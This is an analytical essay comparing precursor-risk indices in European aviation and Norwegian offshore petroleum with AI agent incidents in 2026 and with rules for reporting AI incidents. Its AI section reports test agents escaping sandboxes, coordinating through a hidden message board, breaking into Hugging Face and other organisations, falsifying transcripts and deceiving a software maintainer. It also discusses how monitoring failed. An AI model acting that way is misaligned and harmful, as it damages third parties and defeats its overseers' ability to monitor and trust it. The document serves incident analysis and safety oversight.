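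The regulation gives no accident data to support reading these sums as probabilities. X0, an accident with more than 100 possible deaths, has a value of 1,000,000, and an X1 event has a tenth of that. If these ratios were probabilities, one X1 event in ten would end in disaster, as would one X5 event in 100,000. This reading also assumes that a barrier worth 3 points makes an accident about 30 times less likely in every kind of event, and that barriers fail independently. The same assumption of independence undermined the calculation that cubed the chance of one operator's error at Three Mile Island.

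Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software, makes a related objection to a matrix in British guidance. An ordinal scale shows only the order of its grades, so any numbers in the same order would work equally well, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. The objection applies less directly to the ERCS, because its designers deliberately chose a tenfold step. But a trend can still depend on that choice. Suppose a country has one X1 event in year A and fifty X3 events in year B.

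| Effect of one barrier point | Total for year A | Total for year B | Worse year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, as in the ERCS | 100,000 | 50,000 | A |
| Fivefold | 25,000 | 50,000 | B |

Both versions put X1 above X3, but they disagree about whether safety improved.

The totals also depend heavily on a few red scores. Suppose another country has one X1 event and 500 X4 events, for a total of 150,000. If the authority regrades the X1 as X2, as the second scorer did with the Paris event, the total falls by 60% to 60,000. The US reactor index has the same weakness, since two precursors account for most of its summed risk. However, the steep scale protects the total from changes in how willing staff are to report minor problems, because it would take 10,000 extra X5 reports to add as much as one X1.

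It would be safer to publish the number of events of each colour alongside the sum of the scores, and to check how much the trend changes if the highest-scoring events move by one barrier point. Readers could then see whether a rise came from many reports or from one disputed judgement, though the scores would still not be probabilities.

### Guidance and reviews in 2025 and 2026

The ARMS method remains in use alongside the ERCS, and ICAO (2025) includes it in a course on managing safety risks.

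EASA also keeps a list of hazards that does not depend on scoring single events. *EPAS Volume III 'Safety Risk Portfolios' 2026 Edition* (2025) covers safety issues across European aviation, which the agency reviewed with national authorities and industry. It added two issues, fires in parts of an aircraft that the crew can't reach in flight and synthetic jet fuel that does not meet its specification. The list also includes staff shortages and the loss of unwritten knowledge in organisations. Problems like these may weaken many barriers at once without causing an occurrence that anyone would report, so a sum of event scores could easily miss them.

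Member states had to send their first reports on the use of the ERCS to the Commission and EASA by 31 March 2026, and the next are due five years later. EASA must review them. The most useful evidence would come from having several authorities score the same real occurrence reports and comparing the results, including the barriers they had to assume. If their scores often differed by two barrier points, a hundredfold difference between two countries' totals could be due more to differences in scoring than to differences in aircraft safety.

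## Norwegian offshore petroleum: tracking events inside and outside the risk index

Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), sorts precursors into classes and gives most events the average risk of their class, whereas European aviation authorities score each report separately. Under Havtil's method, a crack in a platform can enter the risk index even if nobody has worked out how close it came to causing an accident. Havtil leaves events without a suitable weight out of the index but still reports most of them every year.

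The yearly survey is called RNNP, from the Norwegian for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activities". According to Havtil (2026), it began in 1999 because employers, unions and authorities were unsure how large changes in the industry had affected safety. The usual measure, injuries that caused lost working time, covered only a small part of overall safety. Vinnem (2025) explains in *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* that companies must submit some of the data and provide the rest voluntarily.

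### What goes into the index

The survey counts "defined hazard and accident situations". Havtil's method report, *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, gives two criteria for choosing them. The situations should together cover every known kind of event that can lead to deaths, apart from ordinary work accidents, and companies should be able to observe and record each one reliably. Ten of them go into the major-accident indicator. The table shows nine of the ten and omits leaks that have caught fire.

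| Situation | Weight on a fixed platform (expected deaths per event) |
|---|---|
| Unignited oil or gas leak of at least 0.1 kg per second | 0.0022 if small, 0.0139 if medium |
| Well control incident | 0.0015 for the mildest grade, 0.56 for a serious flow of shallow gas |
| Other fire | 0.02 |
| Passing ship on collision course | 0.0012 with radar monitoring, 0.0081 without |
| Drifting object on collision course | 0.0009 |
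| Collision with a vessel that serves the field | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Damage to the structure, or failure of stability, anchoring or positioning | 0.016, or 0.32 for the worst cases |
| Leak from a riser (a pipe between the seabed and the platform) or pipeline | 0.29 |
| Serious damage to a riser or pipeline | 0.058 |

Each weight is the average number of deaths expected when such an event occurs. For the mildest well incidents, Havtil's drilling specialists put the chance of a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from the well, at 0.002. Risk analyses of fixed platforms gave about 0.75 deaths per blowout, so the weight is 0.002 × 0.75 = 0.0015. For mobile drilling units, the analyses gave 0.30 deaths per blowout, so the weight is 0.0006. The weight resembles the CCDP of the reactor programme, but it is measured in deaths and applies to a whole class of events.

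For each type of event and facility, Havtil multiplies the number of events by the weight, and then adds up the results:

R = Σ (number of events × weight).

It divides the sum by the hours worked offshore and sets the value for 2005 at 100. Dividing by hours also changes how simple counts compare between years. There were 32 events in both 2024 and 2025, but hours worked rose by about 8%, so events per hour fell by about 7%.

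### What stays outside

Havtil leaves the other situations out of the index for different reasons.

| Situation | How Havtil treats it |
|---|---|
| Evacuation | Counts it separately, because the other weights should already include deaths during evacuation |
| Helicopter incidents | Has experts grade them, because their severity was uncertain |
| Work-related illness | Measures exposure to noise, chemicals and physical strain, because it considers the number of reported cases a poor indicator |
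| Work and diving accidents, people overboard, lifting incidents, dropped objects, releases of hydrogen sulphide, total loss of power | Reports only how often they occur |

Most situations in the last row usually threaten one person or a few, while the index covers major accidents. This is a weaker reason for excluding a total loss of power, which could disable several safeguards at once.

Some events add nothing to the risk index. Havtil has not analysed control room failures since 2005. Pipeline leaks more than 500 metres from a facility have a weight of zero because they are very unlikely to hurt anyone on board. Havtil has no weights for onshore plants because the plants differ too much and an accident could also harm their neighbours. In 2018 it stopped including hydrogen sulphide releases at onshore plants because the plants reported them so differently.

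Helicopters are probably the index's most important omission. Havtil considers them a large part of the total risk to offshore workers, yet an accident like the one at Turøy in 2016 would not affect the index. A group of pilots, technicians and safety staff grades the most serious incidents by whether no barrier, one barrier or at least two remained. This is close to the European aviation method, but Havtil does not convert the grades into expected deaths. In 2025, the group found no incident with fewer than two barriers left. This separate count also excludes a rescue helicopter accident that killed one person off Sotra in February 2024, because it happened during training, which the survey does not cover.

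### The index for 2025, worked through

The 32 events in 2025 were five small leaks, 15 well incidents, three ships on a collision course, three collisions with field vessels and six cases of structural or maritime damage. Fourteen of the well incidents were graded green, the lowest grade, and one was graded red, the highest. In the red incident, water mixed with gas gushed up through the drill floor of a mobile unit during a cutting operation, and the gas spread to several areas.

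Havtil weights an event like this individually. The calculation below is an illustration, not Havtil's own result, and uses two possible weights: 0.015, Havtil's starting point for a high-risk inflow of oil or gas on a mobile unit, and 0.30, the expected deaths in a blowout there. The second is probably too high, because Havtil took the limited volume into account. The calculation also assumes that the well incidents and damage occurred on mobile units, that the leaks and passing ships involved fixed platforms with radar monitoring, and that the three collisions were in the mildest class.

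| Events | Number | Weight | Expected deaths | Share if the red event is 0.015 | Share if it is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural and maritime damage | 6 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 40% | 15% |
| Collisions with field vessels | 3 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 37% | 13% |
| Red well incident | 1 | 0.015 or 0.30 | 0.015 or 0.30 | 9% | 67% |
| Small leaks | 5 | 0.0022 | 0.011 | 7% | 2% |
| Green well incidents | 14 | 0.0006 | 0.008 | 5% | 2% |
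| Ships on collision course | 3 | 0.0012 | 0.004 | 2% | 1% |
| Total | 32 | | 0.164 or 0.449 | 100% | 100% |

The leaks, green well incidents and passing ships make up 22 of the 32 events but only 14% of the lower total and 5% of the higher one. As in the US reactor index, a few events account for most of each total.

Doubling the weight for one class of event raises the total by that class's share of the total. With the lower value for the red event, doubling the weight for structural damage raises the total by 40%, from 0.164 to 0.230. Doubling the weight for green well incidents, the most common kind, raises it by 5%. If the red event has a weight of 0.30, doubling that weight raises the total by 67%.

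The effect on the trend can be smaller, because a class weight applies to every year. When Havtil revised its weights in 2020, it recalculated the whole series from 2000. If structural damage made up 40% of the total in both 2005 and 2025, doubling its weight would leave the 2025 index unchanged relative to 2005. If its share was 20% in 2005 and 40% in 2025, the 2025 index would rise by about 17% (1.4 divided by 1.2). Changing the weight of an individual event affects only that event's year, so other years don't offset it.

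The choice of class can matter even more than the weight. The mildest collision class covers vessels that hit a platform while manoeuvring close to it. If one of the three vessels had arrived at near cruising speed and tried to avoid the platform, its weight would be 0.18 instead of 0.02, which would nearly double the lower total.

### How reliable the weights are

Havtil based most of the weights on 23 risk analyses of individual facilities from 2010 to 2019. It acknowledges that the results differ considerably between facilities of the same type, and attributes this to real differences between the facilities and to the analysis companies' different methods.

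The spread was largest for collisions with field vessels, where eighteen analyses gave between 0.001 and 24.9 deaths per collision. Havtil concluded that some were much too pessimistic. Many assumed that a platform could withstand an impact of 14 megajoules, but a detailed study of one such platform in 2019 found that it could withstand 60. Havtil therefore used what it calls the median, 0.36, for the worst class of collision and set the two milder classes at 50% and 5% of that.

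However, 0.36 is the ninth-smallest of the 18 values. The median of an even number of values is usually the average of the middle two, here 0.36 and 0.97, which is 0.67. The average of all 18 is about 3.7. Using 0.67 would raise every collision weight by about 85%, so doubling a weight is a realistic test of the index.

Havtil uses the same weights for leaks on all normally manned production facilities because it assumes that most victims would be close to the leak, whatever the type of facility. But the five floating production units in its data had at most 0.00074 expected deaths per small leak, about a third of the weight Havtil uses.

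Havtil found most of the risk analyses unsuitable for structural damage, so it estimated the weights from accidents worldwide, partly by calculation and partly by judgement, and adjusted them for Norwegian conditions. This keeps structural damage in the trend, whereas the US reactor programme left its cracked core shrouds unscored in 1994. But it hides differences between events, because all those on the same type of facility count equally unless Havtil puts one in the "supermajor" class, which has about 20 times the weight and no fixed criteria. Havtil counted nine structural damage events in 2024, including five cases of cracks, two losses of position and a lost anchor line.

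The accident record doesn't show whether the weights are right. Between 2005 and 2025, the ten situations in the index led to one death, when a wave hit the COSL Innovator rig in 2015. If every year's total had been as low as 2025's, the expected number of deaths would have been about 3.4. Major accidents tend to kill many people at once, so this difference doesn't show that the weights are too high. If each accident killed 20 people, 3.4 expected deaths would mean 0.17 expected accidents and an 84% chance of none in those 21 years.

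Havtil also acknowledges that it has not systematically assessed the strength of the knowledge behind its indicators, although Norwegian regulations now put more emphasis on uncertainty. It intends to make this assessment eventually.

### Trends from small numbers

Havtil decides whether a count has changed by calculating the range in which it would fall with 90% probability if the underlying rate were steady. The calculation assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that occur at a constant average rate. In the method report's example, the average is six events a year over four years and the range for the next year is 2 to 11, so nine events would not count as a change but 12 would.

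This test misses fairly large changes. If 32 events are expected, the count has to reach about 42 before it stands out. If five leaks are expected, nine would still be within the range.

Havtil responds that the range is only a screening tool to direct attention, and that people must also understand the events behind the numbers. One large leak can be at least as serious as several small ones. Havtil also recognises that the index has become more sensitive to single events as the yearly count has fallen from 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40. It therefore puts more emphasis on the three-year average, which shows a long-term improvement that has levelled off in recent years.

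The three-year average smooths the curve but does not remove the problem. An event with a weight of 0.30 still adds 0.10 to the average in each of three years, which is a lot when all the other events of 2025 add up to about 0.15.

### Tests, questionnaires and interviews

The weights are based on risk analyses that assume a certain quality of barriers. If shutdown valves became less reliable, a small leak would become more dangerous but would keep the same weight. Havtil therefore reports barrier test results alongside the index.

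Havtil calculates the share of failed tests in two ways and publishes both figures because each has a weakness. If one platform has one failure in 10 tests and another has one in 990, pooling the tests gives a failure rate of 0.2%, which hides the first platform's possible problem. Averaging the two platforms' rates gives about 5%, which depends heavily on one failure in a small sample.

In 2025, average failure rates exceeded the industry's norms for several barriers, including the valves that release pressure in an emergency and those that shut off risers. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in a year.

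Every two years, Havtil also sends a questionnaire to everyone working offshore. In 2025, 6,349 people answered, about 26% of the workforce as estimated from hours worked. They most feared dropped objects, which are outside the index, and 43.8% were afraid of them at least several times every half-year. The questionnaire also asks whether workers feel pressure not to report incidents that could "mess up the statistics". Such pressure could make the event counts misleadingly low, but workers reported less of it in 2025 than in 2023.

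Researchers also carry out a qualitative study each year, using methods such as interviews, fieldwork and document analysis. These studies can explore why an indicator has risen or how power relations affect safety work. Their samples are too small for percentages, so the findings add explanations rather than trend data.

### Whether events outside the index led to action

Havtil can act on an event that has no weight in the risk index. In September 2025, a worker died during a lifting operation at the onshore plant at Mongstad. Onshore indicators for events with major-accident potential were at their lowest recorded level that year, according to Havtil's *Annual Report 2025 High level of activity in a complex risk landscape*. Havtil opened an investigation into the death and also investigated a fall and a chemical exposure. But a death would normally lead to an investigation, so this doesn't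 show that counting lifting incidents made a difference.

Helicopter incidents provide better evidence. When similar incidents keep occurring, the survey team proposes improvements, and each year it reports on the status of earlier proposals. This links a count outside the index to specific measures, but does not show that the measures prevented accidents.

The survey may also have influenced national policy. Regjeringen's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel*, a 2026 report by a working group of government, employers and unions, says that several RNNP indicators worsened in the years up to 2017. An earlier working group and a government white paper on safety followed. According to NITO, an engineers' union that took part in the new report, most indicators have improved since 2018, but employees in particular see worrying developments.

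Barrier tests have revealed problems that persist despite years of measurement. Riser shutoff valves have failed closure tests more often than the industry norm of 1% in every year from 2011 to 2025, based on three-year averages. The valves inside wells have exceeded their 2% norm since 2013. Havtil and the companies have known about both problems for over a decade, but neither affects the major-accident index unless it contributes to an event that Havtil counts.

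## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of several outside organisations. AI developers had no accident records or earlier risk analyses comparable to those that let Havtil give a cracked platform a weight. There was no accepted model of how such an event might grow into an accident, and people did not agree on what the accident would be.

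An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Developers test how well their agents can attack computer systems so that they can add suitable safeguards before release. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents away from real systems. They also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure everything the model can do.

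### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, and agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI traced the behaviour to the spring. Agents in training could fetch software packages from an internal store. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not access tried and failed to reach the internet through this store. Within a week, agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other notes there.

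| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Used the store as a message board and reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover and shut the store down |
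| 6–7 July | Lost their old message board | Staff rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None until another alert on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The clearest warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff on call had found the message board and the agents' unauthorised use of the network, but let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain their advice to do so.

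OpenAI's repair in early July resembles NASA's response to the foam loss on STS-7, when NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case. OpenAI blocked the flaw that the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' cooperation mattered. An analyst following NASA's handbook would have asked, without needing a probability, what the same behaviour could lead to if the agents found a second flaw, which they did within days.

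### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity filters off.

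Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that served as proof of success. They did not submit the strings because, according to their written reasoning, they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get round the check they had assumed. According to METR, the attack was mainly a search for information about how the scorer worked.

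The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets. They obtained passwords and other credentials, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines. They went from access to one worker to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached the live systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

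It is unclear what kept the damage from growing. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them before their computing budgets ran out. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. A scorer using the European aviation scheme would have to identify the barrier that stopped the event, which here would mean choosing between a deliberate defence and something close to luck.

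OpenAI had still not noticed when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data. On 19 July, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same attack.

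### What the investigators could establish

The link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in is well supported, because OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in separate investigations. Hugging Face made its announcement five days before OpenAI did. That timing is hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the AI incidents of 2026 were publicity stunts.

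METR's figures for the message board are also fairly reliable. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

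The details are less certain, partly because the agents tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. Every case that METR found was a small and obvious test, but skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. Unlike the staff who cleaned away the evidence at Waterford 3, who were not trying to mislead anyone, many of these agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and investigators had to rely on the same records.

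The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to other agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had misled it deliberately, although it saw no specific case of this.

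OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information. METR says that nothing else important to its conclusions was withheld, except where its report notes it. The investigators did not examine the missed warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response. The account of those warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's own report, which METR had not seen before publication. A company has reasons to play down its mistakes, so OpenAI's report is more credible on the several points where it makes embarrassing admissions.

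METR's scope did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone estimating the risk of a more serious event would need answers to all three questions. OpenAI partly answered the last one. It found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during one of the training runs for the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the model for them.

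### Three other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins by the models at three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment.

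| Model | What happened | What the model did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

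Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been given false information. This reasonably explains how the runs began, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the target as a real system in its reasoning. The newest model behaved best, although Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

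In the second case, an agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, had warned businesses and government bodies about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's report. The access was therefore missing for 12 weeks from the record that the government uses to judge the danger, though the dates do not show how serious it was.

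The third case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

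AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider the decision quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own incident. Although that precursor was well publicised, it did not lead AISI to change its test settings in time.

### Ten runs out of 122

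AISI's case is the only one of the four that comes with a small, complete set of comparable tests. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8.2%. A 95% interval shows how far chance alone could have moved this figure. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 10/122 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

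The calculation treats the 122 runs as independent draws from one population, which they were not. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine of the ten runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
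| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall figure of 8.2% depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's observed rate had stayed the same, the figure would have been 3.4%. The true rate of every model could be far from 8.2%.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Linked runs provide less information than independent ones. If the links halved the effective sample, to 5 cases in 61 runs, the interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

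Even a perfect estimate would apply only to this test, in which the filters were off, the internet was open, and nobody had told the agents which online actions were forbidden. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task could not be solved within its limits. Most people who use an agent at work set it ordinary tasks with the filters on, so the rate per task is probably much lower, but the number of tasks is far larger. If the rate were a thousand times lower and people ran a million tasks a day, there would still be about 82 unsanctioned runs a day. The thousandfold reduction and the million tasks are invented figures, and nobody has published the real ones.

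AISI's 8.2% counts runs in which an agent acted outside the permitted scope, whatever the effect, so it is not the probability of serious harm either. AISI identified no harm from any of the ten runs. Applying the formula used for the shuttle, (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, gives an upper limit of 26%, so ten harmless runs are consistent with about one unsanctioned run in four causing harm, and also with one in a million.

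The rate depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher. But Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real organisations, across many different tests, while AISI counted any clear breach of scope in one difficult exercise. Both sets include Mythos 5, but neither rate measures its general tendency to break rules.

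### Why nobody can multiply out the risk

To score the Hugging Face break-in the way the NRC scores a reactor event, an analyst would need to define an accident and give a probability to each step towards it.

| Step | Available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets a task it cannot solve | No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks | How often this happens in ordinary work |
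| It goes outside its limits | About 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents joined the message board | The exact number of agents, and the rate with safeguards on |
| It reaches real systems | Agents did so in May and again in July | The chance that another flaw exists and an agent finds it |
| Other agents join in | Over 90% of an established group did | Whether agents on other models would do the same |
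| Serious harm follows | One company's systems compromised | An agreed definition of serious harm, and what stopped the attack |

The first row shows how strongly a test's design can affect its result. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. According to METR, the test's creators think that 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible. A developer could probably lower the rate of rule-breaking a great deal by removing these tasks, without changing the model.

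OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents, which is known only as "tens of thousands". The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the agents if there were 20,000, and 0.8% if there were 90,000. Agents may not be the right unit either, because OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join the message board the longer it was allowed to work. A rate per run is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the runs. Norway's regulator can divide by hours worked offshore, but no AI company publishes a comparable total for its agents.

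Counting the 700 attackers as 700 failures would also be misleading. Of the 533 agents METR examined that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. If the agents had acted independently, that share should have been close to the few per cent seen overall. The copies shared the same training, read the same messages and used each other's discoveries. Treating them as independent would repeat the error in the Three Mile Island calculation, which cubed one operator's chance of a mistake. The break-in could reasonably count as one failure with 700 participants, and one event is too few to estimate a rate.

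Reactor analysts can pool decades of records from similar pumps, but a language model may be replaced within months, and its successor can behave very differently, as the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in AISI's test suggests. Even a single model changes during training. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model that led the attack, and METR could not run it to see how often it would do the same thing again. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but nobody outside OpenAI can now measure how often the model fails in this way.

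Test results may not carry over to normal use. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. The company describes some of these results as preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the figure is right, a rate measured without those protections could overstate the danger to the public by a factor of 100. The reduction would be much less relevant to the danger inside AI companies, where research models often run without them.

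A model may also act differently if it thinks it is in a simulation. Claude's reasoning shows this in Anthropic's cases. AISI has a mixed picture of what its agents took to be real and does not know when, if ever, they identified their targets as real people. An analyst can't correct for this without knowing how the same model would act if it were sure its surroundings were real, and a test designed to find out could itself make the model doubt that they are.

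The last obstacle is defining the accident. Reactor analysts agree that they are estimating the chance of core damage. For the Hugging Face event, the accident could be defined as a stolen database, an attack that spreads to thousands of companies, or agents that people can no longer shut down. The event is not a precursor under the first definition, because the accident has already happened, while under the third the accident may have been many steps away.

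People also disagree about what kind of failure it was. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as searching for solutions. METR, publishing on the same day as OpenAI, concluded that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's view that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. This classification affects the event tree. If security failed, the next step depends on how many flaws remain in the sandbox. If alignment failed, a stronger sandbox would only delay the problem, and the analyst needs to know what else the model might do to get a passing score.

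The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log every incident and investigate the causes of the worst ones. A complete log would supply the missing counts, but it would not show how far the results apply to the next model or which accident the counts should be measured against.

### What the organisations stopped, and on what grounds

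OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all halted work without publishing an estimate of the risk. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 20 July, when it had evidence that its agents might be responsible for the break-in. By 23 July it had shut down the work using that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of the models derived from it.

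Anthropic acted on weaker evidence, stopping every cybersecurity evaluation on 23 July, the first day of its review, because some transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three break-ins the next day. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training.

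AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert, after finding the malicious code that an agent had proposed to a real project. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It said it treated the matter as serious because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". The NRC similarly counts poor understanding of an event as a reason to send an investigation team. AISI will now require staff to justify internet access in each evaluation, although such access used to be the default in this kind of test.

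Anthropic's search is the best evidence that sharing a precursor can be useful even if nobody can give it a probability. The earliest break-in it found dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. These events might have stayed unknown without OpenAI's disclosure. In 1983, the reviewers of the first reactor precursor study similarly proposed sending every candidate event to every plant. AISI is now also checking its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

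OpenAI's most important change may be to how it handles doubtful alerts. On 27 June, staff let a run continue although they had found agents misusing the network. Under the new procedure, severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The operators at Dresden 2 followed the same principle when they found air in a cooling pipe. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It reached this conclusion after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on an incident nobody had studied.

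The rule will work only if alerts are fairly rare and staff are willing to act on them. Agents often look for shortcuts, and OpenAI itself finds it hard to distinguish a clever solution from a forbidden one. If the monitor pages staff many times a night, they will be under pressure to dismiss doubtful alerts as false, much as NASA came to treat foam loss as routine. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it receives or how many have led to a pause.

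An operator that stops must also decide when to restart, which is harder without a probability estimate. In July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over the software store, based on a repair to the one flaw it knew about. It now reviews each kind of work separately and requires a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and human review. These conditions make an escape less likely to succeed and more likely to be noticed, but they do not measure how often agents would still attempt one.

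## Rules for reporting and ranking AI incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mostly decided for themselves what to publish about their agents' break-ins and when. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some incidents, but usually only after serious harm. By contrast, US reactor operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, although no core was damaged that year. If operators had to report only core damage, the precursor programme would have had no reports to screen.

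### What counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

*Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report, but only ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. It may send an incomplete report first. Near misses do not count, because one of the listed harms must have followed. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and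 reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one purpose of the duty, and excluding near misses fits poorly with that purpose.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before those dates.

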